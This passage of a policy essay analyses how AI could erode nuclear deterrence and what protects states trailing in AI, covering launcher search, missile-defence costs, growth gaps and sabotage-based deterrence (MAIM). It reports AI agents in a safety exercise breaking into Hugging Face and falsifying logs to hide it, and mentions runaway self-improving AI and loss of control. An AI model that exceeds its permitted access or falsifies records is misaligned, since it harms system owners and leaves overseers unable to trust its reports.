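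Ordinary trucks and decoys make the search harder still. If a country has 100 launchers and 99,900 other large trucks, an AI system that recognises 99% of the launchers and mistakes 1% of the other trucks for launchers will flag 99 launchers and 999 ordinary trucks, and miss one launcher. Following each vehicle for longer would remove many of the mistakes, but the defender can cause more by building decoys that look and behave like launchers.

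Many of the other countermeasures are cheap too. Crews can put netting over roads, park in tunnels and under bridges, and move in short bursts at night or under cloud. Radar satellites make darkness and cloud less useful, though, and the defender might then have to shoot them down, which would be very provocative. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes the missiles and the search for them as two systems that evolve together. A trailing state can keep up with less capable AI, but it needs to know roughly what the other side's AI can recognise.

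### Silos

AI helps an attacker least against silos, because silos can't move and satellites have already photographed them. Accurate weapons made them vulnerable. AI might still help an attacker work out which silos hold missiles by analysing the traffic and maintenance around them. It could also reassign weapons during an attack. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Long gives the example of a missile that fails at launch. AI could quickly find another to cover the same target and check whether using it would leave a different target uncovered. An attacker that can do this needs fewer spare warheads.

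The defender can dig more silos than it has missiles and secretly move the missiles between them, so that the attacker has to hit every silo. The defender can also plan to fire its missiles before the attacking warheads arrive, a policy known as **launch on warning**.

### Command and control

A hidden missile can't be used to retaliate if nobody can order its crew to fire. The United States has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, bunkers and aircraft, for detecting an attack, consulting leaders and passing on their orders. AI might make it easier to follow mobile command posts or aim weapons at satellites. AI won't help much against a bunker 700 metres underground, which an attacker may be unable to destroy even if they already know where it is.

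Cyberattack is harder to assess. An intruder might blind the sensors or delay an order long enough for other weapons to find the launchers. AI systems have become much better at cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has had them carry out multi-step attacks on simulated networks. By 2026, developers had restricted full access to some of their own models because they judged the models' hacking skills dangerous.

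These tests and decisions show that AI can do much of a skilled hacker's work, but they don't show that it can get into a nuclear command network. A test network has a way in, and the testers can run the attack again if it fails. Nuclear command systems are among a state's best-protected networks. They may have no connection to the internet, and they use several separate channels with different software, some of it very old. The attacker would probably have to get in long before a war and stay there unnoticed, and if the defender found the intrusion, it might conclude that a first strike was coming. The attacker also couldn't rehearse on the real network, so it would have to build a copy based on whatever its spies had learned.

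Stuxnet shows that hackers can reach control systems that aren't connected to the internet. It probably got into the Iranian plant on a portable drive, and the attackers had reportedly tested it on real centrifuges of the same type. But it broke only about 1,000 of the plant's several thousand centrifuges, and Iran replaced them. That much damage was useful for a sabotage campaign, but an attack on nuclear command that left most of the system working would be a disaster for the attacker.

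Some states have also arranged to retaliate without a working command system. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which the commander would open after concluding that an attack had destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which was meant to pass on authority to launch if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff. Accounts differ on how automatic it was and whether it was ever fully in use.

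A hacker who never got near the launch orders might still corrupt the information that leaders use to decide whether an attack is happening. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, points out that the US Air Force alone owns over 100 nuclear command systems, and that many ordinary military networks feed information into them or could do so. The defender can also use AI to find flaws in its software before an enemy does, or to route orders around damaged links.

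### The case that deterrence holds

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think nuclear deterrence will probably survive, because an attacker would have to solve all these problems together. Finding most of the submarines isn't enough, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker also has to destroy submarines, trucks and silos at nearly the same moment, without ever having tested the whole plan. The defender only has to keep some of its weapons hidden, which it can often do with simple equipment. Lalwani cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that AI could also offset better sensors by helping states deceive each other.

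Winter-Levy adds that a leader might not act even if the technology worked. Suppose an AI system reports the position of every Chinese weapon, and the president thinks there is a 5% chance that China has fooled it. Attacking would then carry at least a 5% risk of losing American cities, even if the system calculated a much lower risk. Winter-Levy also notes that the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union when only America had the bomb. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the United States had few bombs at first and the Soviet army might have overrun Western Europe in reply.

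One objection is that the attacker may not need to destroy everything. Like Wohlstetter and Rowen, many American officials have thought it worth destroying enemy weapons just to reduce the number of deaths at home, a policy called damage limitation. If AI reduced the retaliation an attacker expected from 300 warheads to five, the attacker might take greater risks in a crisis, even if it would never start a nuclear war unprovoked. McGeorge Bundy would have answered that five is far too many. But if the defender's leaders don't believe five warheads are enough to deter the attacker, they may back down even if Bundy was right.

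The speed of AI progress raises a bigger doubt. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect the defender to respond to each improvement, but they acknowledge that a sudden leap in AI could change their conclusion. Soldiers can put up netting within days, but building a new class of submarine takes more than a decade. The defender also may not know that it has to respond. It would probably notice thousands of new sensors in the ocean, but it can't see new software that gets more out of data its rival already collects. This is worrying because American intelligence during the Cold War was repeatedly better than informed outsiders believed.

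Winter-Levy replies that armed forces take much longer to adopt a technology than engineers take to invent it, especially if one mistake could lead to the destruction of the country's cities. That seems right for a splendid first strike, which nobody could improvise. The argument is less reassuring about crises, because a government could start making bolder threats as soon as it believed its new intelligence.

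Their case is therefore most convincing for a large state with several kinds of launcher and some years to adapt. *F(s)* still rises as the leader's search improves, but the defender can often counter the increase with cheap measures. A state with a few launchers of one kind has much less room for error.

### The fear of being found

An attacker's doubts can protect a small force even when AI can locate its launchers. But a government that thinks its rival might have found its launchers has reason to act before it knows for sure, even if the AI hasn't found them.

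| Response | What it protects against | New danger |
|---|---|---|
| Move launchers faster and more often | Tracking | Road accidents involving nuclear missiles |
| Send fewer messages to the forces | Interception | Crews may miss an order or a correction |
| Let local commanders fire | Loss of the leadership | Unauthorised launch |
| Build more warheads and launchers | Loss of some of the force | An arms race |
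| Launch on warning | Destruction of missiles in silos | Nuclear war over a false alarm |

Shanahan, a retired American general, warns that AI that can reliably find submarines and mobile launchers could also tempt a state to strike first, for fear of losing its weapons if it waited. Its rival may know this and become more willing to attack too.

Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, saw that American advances could push China either to build a larger force or to adopt launch on warning. China has since dug the 300 new silos, and the US Defense Department says China is also preparing to launch on warning. Launching on warning would make the silos less of a weakness, but Chinese leaders would have to decide within minutes whether a warning was real.

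In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a malfunction and reported it as one. AI might give someone in his position more time to check by recognising a launch sooner. But Horowitz points out that programmers would have to train such a system on simulated attacks, since there are hardly any real ones. People also tend to trust machines too much, particularly under pressure. In his Federation of American Scientists paper, Long is less worried, because existing warning systems are partly automated and can raise false alarms too.

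Fast AI-assisted wars with conventional weapons could have a similar effect. A government that expects to lose its army or its headquarters within hours may delegate launch authority in advance or plan to fire early. Horowitz argues that states confident in their second strike will be less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces. If he is right, the states with the weakest forces will be under the most pressure to automate, and they may also be the least able to test the systems they build. Perimeter partly fits this pattern. According to Long, Soviet leaders had neither a clear succession nor much trust in their officers, so a partly automatic system looked safer to them than delegating the decision.

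In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) calls such promises necessary but insufficient, because governments haven't agreed on definitions or on how to hold each other to them. The Biden-Xi agreement doesn't stop either country from using AI to search for the other's submarines. Kimball wants nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. That would reduce the danger of a false alarm, but a state that has just lost confidence in its hidden weapons will be the least willing to do it.

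### Which small arsenals are most exposed?

Lieber and Press expect the most powerful countries to keep their forces safe, while countries with smaller arsenals struggle to do so. The number of warheads matters less than the variety of launchers an attacker has to find, how much room those launchers have to hide, and who is looking for them.

North Korea's force is probably the most exposed. It has perhaps 50 warheads and relies mainly on mobile launchers in a small country with few good roads. American and South Korean aircraft and satellites watch it closely, and South Korea openly plans to destroy the missiles before launch if an attack looks imminent. Mountains and many tunnels help North Korea, but it has no missile submarines on regular patrol. It also lacks a good early-warning network, so it can't safely rely on launch on warning. Letting local commanders fire is easier for a poor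 state, but it frightens other countries more.

Pakistan also depends on mobile launchers and aircraft. India's surveillance is far weaker than America's, so Pakistan's force is safer from its main rival than it would be from the United States. That could change quickly if India bought better AI or a friendly power shared intelligence with it. India has more territory in which to hide its own force and a few missile submarines, but a fleet that small may have only one boat at sea, or none.

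Britain has put all its nuclear weapons on submarines and usually has only one submarine on patrol. That boat is very hard to find, but it leaves from a known base and passes through waters that an enemy can watch. A single undetected pursuer could put the whole deterrent at risk. France is somewhat less vulnerable because it also has nuclear-armed aircraft. Both countries are allies of the United States, which has the best AI, and they would be in a much worse position if their main rival, Russia, had it instead.

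China is the hardest case for an attacker because it has about 600 warheads on trucks, in silos and on submarines, a huge territory and advanced AI of its own. Wu (2019) thought it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level. But he also considered that level far from assured, so China could maintain it and still feel insecure. Glaser and Fetter (2016) noted that the American decision whether to keep trying to limit damage from a Chinese attack had received little public attention, and quoted Chinese experts who wanted a plain answer to "do you accept mutual vulnerability or not?" Unless the United States says yes, Chinese planners have to assume that it will keep searching for their weapons.

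## Could a state far ahead in AI outbuild a small deterrent?

A country that can't find all of its rival's missiles could still try to overwhelm them by building more satellites to search for launchers, more weapons to hit them, and more interceptors to stop any missiles that survive. This has always cost too much. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that AI could make it affordable by the mid-2030s.

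Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, lists six things an attacker must do to escape retaliation: prevent a launch on warning, sink the submarines, destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, shoot down any missiles that survive, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. He thinks the obstacle has been expense, not physics. If AI did most of the research and engineering, the leading state's costs might fall about tenfold while the lagging state's stayed the same.

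In his illustration, a missile costs the laggard $1 million and an interceptor costs the leader $10 million, so the leader can't win a spending race. AI then cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000, which makes stopping a missile cheaper than building one. That is a hundredfold drop, whereas the tenfold saving he predicts would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

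Interceptors also miss. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale gives each of America's 44 long-range interceptors a 55% chance of hitting a warhead. Firing four at one warhead raises the chance to about 96%, so for that level of protection the leading state has to buy four interceptors for each warhead it expects to face.

| | Four interceptors | One missile | Leader spends per $1 of missile |
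|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $40 million | $1 million | $40 |
| Leader's costs fall tenfold | $4 million | $1 million | $4 |
| Leader's costs fall a hundredfold | $400,000 | $1 million | $0.40 |
| Leader's fall a hundredfold, laggard's tenfold | $400,000 | $100,000 | $4 |

The last row matters because the lagging state will probably have some AI too and is building a kind of missile engineers have understood for decades. Its costs don't have to fall as far as the leader's to keep the old advantage. Better interceptors would help the leader because it could fire fewer at each warhead.

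### What AI can and can't make cheaper

If AI eliminates a share *f* of the cost of something, the cost falls by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). A tenfold reduction requires eliminating 90% of the cost, and a hundredfold reduction requires eliminating 99%.

Pimpale looked at the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28 to 48% of their spending, and overheads such as legal and financial work another 21 to 22%. The remaining 31 to 51% went on building and launching rockets, including materials, welding and engineers' time. If AI did all the research and office work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to cut the cost of building and launching by two-thirds to four-fifths.

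Pimpale answers that the price of parts includes a lot of hidden office work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000, although the camera and electronics inside may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers design and testing, spread over a small number of sales. Extra paperwork and security clearances add to the cost of military equipment. AI could therefore save more than the accounts suggest, though some testing is physical and would still take time and money.

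But young launch companies are probably a poor guide to mass production. They spend heavily on designing new rockets and sell relatively few. If a government orders 100,000 interceptors, it can spread the design cost over all of them, and most of the price of each one will be materials, assembly and launch. AI would save a smaller share of the price at exactly the scale Pimpale has in mind. (Mass production would lower the price too, but it would do so without AI.)

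Pimpale thinks AI and better management could cut the price of a ground-based interceptor from $70 million to about $3 million. The silo costs another $21 million, mostly for labour and materials, and he doesn't expect AI to lower that by much. With one interceptor per silo, the total would therefore fall less than fourfold, from $91 million to $24 million. The leading state could save more by storing several interceptors together. Pimpale also accepts that human workers can run experiments only so fast, and that much of the knowledge needed for manufacturing isn't written down anywhere an AI could learn it.

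### What it takes to stop one missile

The most ambitious defence would use satellites to ram a missile while its engines are still burning, before it can release its warheads and decoys. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on AI and deterrence, claims that the United States would need more than 1,600 of these space-based interceptors to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18. The figure appears to come from the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), which studied how to stop one North Korean missile or a salvo of ten.

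The number is so high because a satellite in low orbit can't hover over North Korea. It circles the Earth, and at any moment nearly all of the interceptors are too far away to help. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate how many it takes to keep one within reach. An interceptor that travels at *v* kilometres per second can reach a missile within

*v* × (*b* − *r*) kilometres,

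where *b* is how many seconds the missile's engines burn and *r* is how long the defence takes to detect the launch and release the interceptor. The number of satellites is roughly the area of the Earth that they patrol divided by the area of a circle with that radius. The table applies this method to launches from North Korea, with an interceptor speed of 4 kilometres per second and a release time of 30 seconds.

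| Engines burn for | Interceptor's reach | Satellites needed per missile |
|---|---|---|
| 190 seconds | 640 km | about 270 |
| 100 seconds | 280 km | about 1,400 |
| 60 seconds | 120 km | about 7,700 |

Stopping a salvo of four missiles whose engines burn for 100 seconds would therefore take more than 5,000 satellites. North Korea may not be able to build such a missile yet, but the physicist Richard Garwin estimated in 1990 that one would be only about 5% heavier than a slower-burning missile. By accepting that extra weight, a laggard could make its rival buy five times as many satellites.

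Real constellations would have to be larger than the table suggests, because the method assumes that interceptors reach full speed instantly and never miss. These assumptions may partly explain why the figure of 1,600 is so much higher than 270 for a missile that North Korea already has.

### Golden Dome

President Donald Trump ordered a national missile shield in January 2025, and his administration soon named it Golden Dome. That May he said it would cost $175 billion and be ready in three years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the project, has since raised the estimate to $185 billion, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026).

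In May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system meeting Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Its design includes 7,800 space-based interceptors, which could engage up to ten missiles launched at nearly the same time. Defense One (2026) reports that without them the total would fall to $448 billion. The interceptors would therefore cost about $740 billion, or $74 billion for each of the ten missiles. Even if AI cut this cost tenfold, the United States would pay over $7 billion for each missile it could engage at once.

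These estimates are very uncertain because the government has kept much of the design secret. Tom Karako, a missile defence expert, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that CBO had to assume how many interceptors the system would need and of what type. Stein and colleagues suspect that CBO assumed a release time of only about 15 seconds, which would make its constellation too small if the real system took longer. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute estimates a range of $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

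Guetlein told Congress in the spring of 2026 that the space-based interceptors wouldn't go into production unless they were affordable. Congress had provided about $25 billion for missile defence the year before, and the Pentagon was asking for $17 billion more. Even the full CBO system would struggle against a much larger North Korean force. SOFX, a defence news site, reports that the US Defense Intelligence Agency thinks North Korea could have 50 intercontinental missiles by 2035. If it launched all 50 together, the space layer could engage only ten, leaving the rest to ground-based interceptors.

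Pimpale is far more optimistic about cost. He thinks that 100,000 space-based interceptors could cost about $20 billion, if each weighs a tonne and costs $100,000 to build and $100 per kilogram to launch. Stein and colleagues put the current price of a launch on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket at about $4,200 per kilogram. At that price, the launches alone would cost $420 billion. Satellites in such low orbits last only about five years, so the owner would have to replace a fifth of them every year.

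If Pimpale's prices are right, AI makes a missile shield affordable for a rich country, but the shield still costs more than the missiles it is meant to stop. He allows 10,000 interceptors for each missile in a salvo, so each additional missile launched from the same area costs the leader $2 billion. If a missile and its launcher cost $100 million, the leader spends $20 for every dollar the laggard spends.

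But if a first strike destroys 95% of the laggard's missiles on the ground, the laggard has to buy 20 missiles, for $2 billion, to have one left to launch. The two sides are then spending about the same, leaving aside the cost of the strike, and a more successful strike would put the leader ahead. This is the best version of Pimpale's argument, and he accepts that a defence against an intact arsenal will probably remain infeasible. The shield is dangerous to a small deterrent mainly because it could stop missiles from the few launchers that a first strike missed.

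### Decoys and other ways through

Cheaper ground-based interceptors may be a more serious threat. Suppose one submarine survives and launches ten missiles, each with eight warheads. The 44 American interceptors could stop about 24 of the 80 warheads. Now suppose AI has made interceptors cheap enough to deploy 100 rockets, each carrying 20 small kill vehicles, which steer into warheads and destroy them. The defender could then make 25 attempts at each warhead, and almost certainly no warheads would get through. At Pimpale's prices this might cost a few billion dollars, much less than a fleet of missile submarines.

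The laggard's best reply is decoys. In space, a light balloon travels along the same path as a heavy warhead, so the defence may have to shoot at both. If each of the 80 warheads travels with 20 convincing decoys, the 2,000 kill vehicles have 1,680 objects to chase, and about 31 warheads get through. Pimpale proposes using lasers to tell the decoys from the warheads. A laser pulse boils a little material off whatever it hits, and the recoil pushes a balloon off course but hardly moves a warhead. The laggard could then build heavier decoys, but its missiles would have to carry fewer of them.

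The state that is behind has other cheap ways to defeat a space-based defence. It can saturate the defence by launching many missiles from one place at once, or draw away interceptors with unarmed rockets that resemble missiles. It can also shoot the satellites down. According to Stein and colleagues, an American weapons laboratory estimated in 1990 that small ground-launched weapons could destroy undefended interceptor satellites at a fortieth of the satellites' cost. Pimpale replies that few of these weapons would survive a first strike. That may be true of a surprise attack, but a country that saw the shield being built could attack the satellites before the shield was finished, though it would risk starting the war it feared.

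Some weapons avoid missile defences altogether. As head of the US Missile Defense Agency, Heath Collins told senators that Russia was still developing the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Russia has also built a nuclear-armed underwater drone, the Poseidon. Pimpale doubts that the Poseidon is much of a threat, because it can attack only the coast and sonar could detect it on the way. In theory a state could also smuggle bombs into its rival's cities, but to deter the rival it would have to reveal that they were there, and the rival would then look for them. These weapons make it harder for a rival to be sure that its defence is perfect, but a government would be unwise to rely on them alone.

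### Buying time

Pimpale estimates that an effective shield would take three to five years to build, and nobody could hide it. The state behind in AI would have time to respond, and China seems to be responding already. The Federation of American Scientists reports a US Defense Department estimate that China has probably loaded more than 100 of its new silos. According to SOFX, the Defense Intelligence Agency expects China to have 700 intercontinental missiles by 2035, up from 400.

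Past rivals could adapt before losing their deterrents because military technology improved in small steps. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* imagines that the United States had instead acquired a finished intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. Washington would have been tempted to strike before the Soviets could spread out their forces, and Moscow to strike before Washington did.

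AI might produce that kind of leap. If the leader takes four years to build a shield and the laggard takes three to build enough missiles and decoys to get past it, the laggard is safe as long as it notices within a year. If AI cuts the leader's time to one year and the laggard still needs three, the laggard loses its deterrent for two years.

The essay therefore concludes that a deterrent mainly gives the lagging state time. A leading state that isn't sure a first strike will work holds back, and the lagging state can use the delay to improve its forces, which makes the leading state unsure again. This can go on indefinitely if the lagging state's AI is good enough to keep up, but otherwise the deterrent only postpones defeat.

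According to the essay, an American lead in AI probably wouldn't be enough against China. China can use its own AI to automate factories, advise its leaders and develop new weapons, so it should be able to keep the outcome of an attack uncertain.

Russia has a much larger arsenal than China but almost no AI industry. The essay expects Russia's economy and other sources of influence to decline until it has little left but its nuclear weapons and could collapse politically, as the Soviet Union did. Russia could plausibly lose influence this way, but it isn't clear that it would lose its floor. In the 1990s Russia was poor and badly weakened, and no foreign power took its territory or chose its government. Economic decline would threaten the floor if Russia could no longer maintain its missiles, or if the state leading in AI built defences that Russia couldn't afford to overcome.

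According to the essay, the smaller nuclear states are much easier to disarm. Many of them also depend on a larger country for essentials, as North Korea does on China for food and coal. But China has had that leverage for decades and hasn't got North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A leading state wouldn't need a favourable cost ratio if its economy became large enough. Spending $20 to cancel each dollar of a rival's spending is ruinous for a country five times as rich as its rival, but manageable for one a thousand times as rich. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores how AI might produce such a gap without war.

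When two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative size doesn't change. But if AI and robots can do most work, a country can turn output into more workers, who produce more output, and growth may speed up as the economy gets bigger. Forethought, a research organisation, models this with the formula

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *k* is a constant and *t* is time. Suppose the leader's economy starts at twice the size of its rival's, and they initially grow at 4% and 2% a year. After 20 years the leader is six times as large, and after 24 years it is 26 times as large. In the 25th year the formula makes the leader's output infinite, so it can't hold that long, but the early part shows how a modest lead could grow.

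Trade is one obstacle to outgrowing the rest of the world. If the other countries trade with each other, their combined economy should grow faster than the leader's as long as it is larger. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output, and the United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks AI could raise the US share above half, since Britain's share rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The leader would also have to replace imports it can't easily make, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips, though it might accept a few bad years in return for permanent dominance.

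Forethought admits that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists put the chance of an exceptionally rapid advance in AI at only 14%. RAND modelled an economy that makes full use of AI agents and found that it could grow 3.8 percentage points faster. A country that kept that up for 20 years would roughly double in size relative to a rival that didn't. That would strain a floor that has to rise with the leader's spending, but it wouldn't overwhelm one that already works against a country many times richer.

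*AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026) considers a more extreme case, in which the first project to build human-level AI quickly builds something far more capable and becomes, in effect, a world government. The project might be able to disarm every other power without bloodshed. Whether this could happen depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, and how much the project needs from outsiders. Other countries might preserve the balance of power by threatening war, or by withholding parts needed to make chips, until the leader gave them a copy of the AI. A nuclear deterrent could make a threat of war believable, but only if its owner acted before the leader got too far ahead.

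### How quickly others catch up

According to Forethought, the best reason to doubt that one country could outgrow the world is diffusion, the spread of technology from leaders to followers. Copying a discovery is easier than making one, which helps explain why Japan and China once grew much faster than the United States. If German workers used American AI systems to learn how to build advanced robots in German factories, many of the new robots would be in Germany. To stop this, Washington would have to block sales its own companies wanted to make. In January 2026, however, its policy was to establish American dominance through technology exports, according to the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026).

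Pimpale put the American lead over China at about seven months in 2026. Chinese companies publish many of their models as open weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run them. If the published models are close to China's best, a country with no AI industry could be less than a year behind in software. Pimpale expects a wider gap for Russia in the 2030s, with its military using open models several years behind the best. China or its companies might also stop publishing their strongest models once those models become important for national security.

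A seven-month lag can be trivial or decisive, depending on how fast the leader is growing. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, compares this to a bicycle race reaching a downhill stretch. The leader speeds up first, so the same gap in time becomes a larger gap in distance. If the follower reaches each level of output seven months after the leader, the leader's advantage is as follows.

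| Leader's output doubles every | Leader's output compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 2% larger |
| Year | 50% larger |
| Month | 128 times as large |

So diffusion protects a follower well at growth rates close to today's, and fairly well even if output doubles every year. It fails if output doubles every month. Forethought thinks growth that fast might eventually be possible, but no economy has come close to it.

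A laggard also doesn't need the best AI to keep its deterrent. Faster-burning missiles and decoys are old ideas, and an AI model a year out of date could still help engineers build them. A small state would have more trouble turning designs into weapons. North Korea could download a good Chinese model, but it would have few chips to run it on and, under sanctions, few of the machine tools needed to build its designs.

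## What protects a state trailing in AI when nuclear threats are not credible?

Only nine states have nuclear weapons. The other 180 or so can't threaten a country far ahead in AI with the loss of its cities, and even the nine can't plausibly threaten that over a trade rule or a cancelled software contract. (The United States promises to defend many of the states without nuclear weapons, but that doesn't help them if the country putting on the pressure is the United States.)

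*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes "subnuclear dominance", in which a lead in AI lets one state overpower others while nuclear deterrence stays intact. A leading state might achieve this in several ways, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### Domination without a war

A state leading in AI can make many small demands instead of one large one. Suppose that each demand takes 1% of the control a weaker state still has over its own affairs, and that the weaker state would risk a war only over a demand that took 10%. It gives way every time, and after 50 demands it has lost about 40% of its control. This was Kahn's worry about repeated Munichs. Since 2013 China has tightened its hold on much of the South China Sea in this way, by building artificial islands and sending coastguard ships, and no single step has started a war. AI might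 help a leading state estimate how much each government will tolerate, but this is speculative.

AI has already made cyberattacks easier. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), government and industry see Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, as an unprecedented cyberweapon that can get into government databases, banks and health systems. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Nobody reports that a government ordered this, but one could order a similar attack and deny it. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* adds that AI could imitate another country's coding style, so the victim might blame the wrong attacker.

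But deniability limits what the leader can gain. A government that doesn't know who is shutting down its hospitals doesn't know whose demands to meet, and if the leader tells it, the attack is no longer deniable. Secret attacks are therefore better for weakening a country than for making it obey. Nobody knows whether a leader could keep a country weak for years without getting caught.

The idea that AI could talk foreign officials into submission has the least support. In experiments, chatbots have changed some people's political opinions, but the subjects were mostly members of the public who had agreed to a short conversation. A minister has advisers, rivals and good reasons to be suspicious. The more realistic danger may be that a ministry relies on a foreign AI system for summaries and drafts, and officials might not notice a slight slant in them. This is also speculation, since there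 is no well-documented case of it happening.

By contrast, governments already deny each other access to AI. In November 2026 the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips and tightened exports to several other countries, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* lists Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil as countries that now need American licences for such chips, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The restrictions were meant to stop Chinese firms from renting computing power abroad, but they also gave Washington a veto over what five other countries can build. It is unclear whether a government would give up something vital to regain access, and the answer probably depends on how much of the country stops working without AI.

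A leader might also come to dominate without doing anything hostile. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, compares today's middle powers to handloom weavers, who profited from cheap machine-made yarn until power looms replaced them. A country may likewise profit from cheap AI until AI can produce whatever the country sells. It would then have little to bargain with. Tom Davidson of Forethought imagines the United States producing 99% of the world's output. But he says this might not happen, because AI creates value by working with factories, skilled people and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. A whole country also has more ways to adapt than a single trade does.

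### Holding a floor or being granted one

In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Ukraine had never had full control of the warheads, so it didn't give up a working deterrent. Russia broke its promise in 2014 and again in 2022. The promise was a granted floor, which lasts only while the stronger party chooses to respect it. A missile submarine is a self-held floor, because it still works without the stronger party's consent.

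A granted floor offers some protection, because the stronger party may have good reasons to keep its word and may face consequences for breaking it. But this protection depends on the stronger party's intentions, which can change with an election, so it doesn't support the claim that those with enough power are safe however far others pull ahead.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states defend themselves by threatening to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War. The main target would be what they call an intelligence recursion, in which a huge number of AI systems design their successors without human help. This might turn a lead of a few months into one too large for anyone to close. The rival might also lose control of the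 systems it had made, which would threaten its allies too.

The sabotage would start small. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney lists the possible steps in order of severity: cyberattacks on data centres, covert sabotage (such as hiring criminals to cut cables), the assassination of researchers, and missile strikes. The last steps are nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which would burn out electronics across much of the country.

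In Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, the argument depends on three main conditions:

- **Rivals can see what is happening.** They would spy on each other at first and later agree to inspections.
- **AI projects stay vulnerable.** The best systems need billions of dollars' worth of chips in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. The companies' security is poor, and other states can block their supplies. States should avoid hardening their data centres in ways that would look like preparation for a race.
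- **Rivals know roughly what would provoke an attack.** They should discuss this in advance and agree on how sabotage would escalate.

MAIM protects the weaker state by holding the leader back, so it isn't a floor in the strict sense. It limits the gap between them, and it has to keep doing so for as long as anyone might try to race. A state that sabotages the leader also needs some way to stop it from hitting back, so MAIM suits China or Russia much better than Chile.

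Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and gives his confidence in each, assuming the earlier ones hold. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every kind of thinking. He gives a 60% chance that China would then use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Together, these estimates give MAIM about a 25% chance of working. They also give a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. These are one analyst's guesses, but they make the dangerous outcome about two-thirds as likely as the intended one.

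Superintelligence will probably leave no physical trace like the radioactive particles that American aircraft collected on paper filters after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. Even with that evidence, some officials didn't believe the test had happened, according to the Modern War Institute. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state might hide a data centre underground or spread the work over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on AI companies and don't need much encouragement. They are probably right that nobody can hide a giant data centre today. But satellites can't show whether the chips inside are serving customers or automating research, so a rival would need sources inside the company. Companies that take the threat of sabotage seriously will try to remove those sources.

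**Timing.** David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, a key assumption is that rivals can monitor some level of progress and interrupt it before it leads to smarter-than-human AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months to years between recursion and superintelligence, and that states could draw an earlier line if the time turned out to be shorter. However, an earlier line is harder to justify because the projects it would prohibit look more like ordinary business.

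The leader can also approach any line by adding a little computing power at a time. Delaney's reply, a good one, is that a vague line can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what a drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably send more drones if it knew they would never be shot down.

Another difficulty is that any regime like MAIM would be temporary, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), because better chips and algorithms would keep making dangerous projects easier. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will last for some years, until states can verify an agreement.

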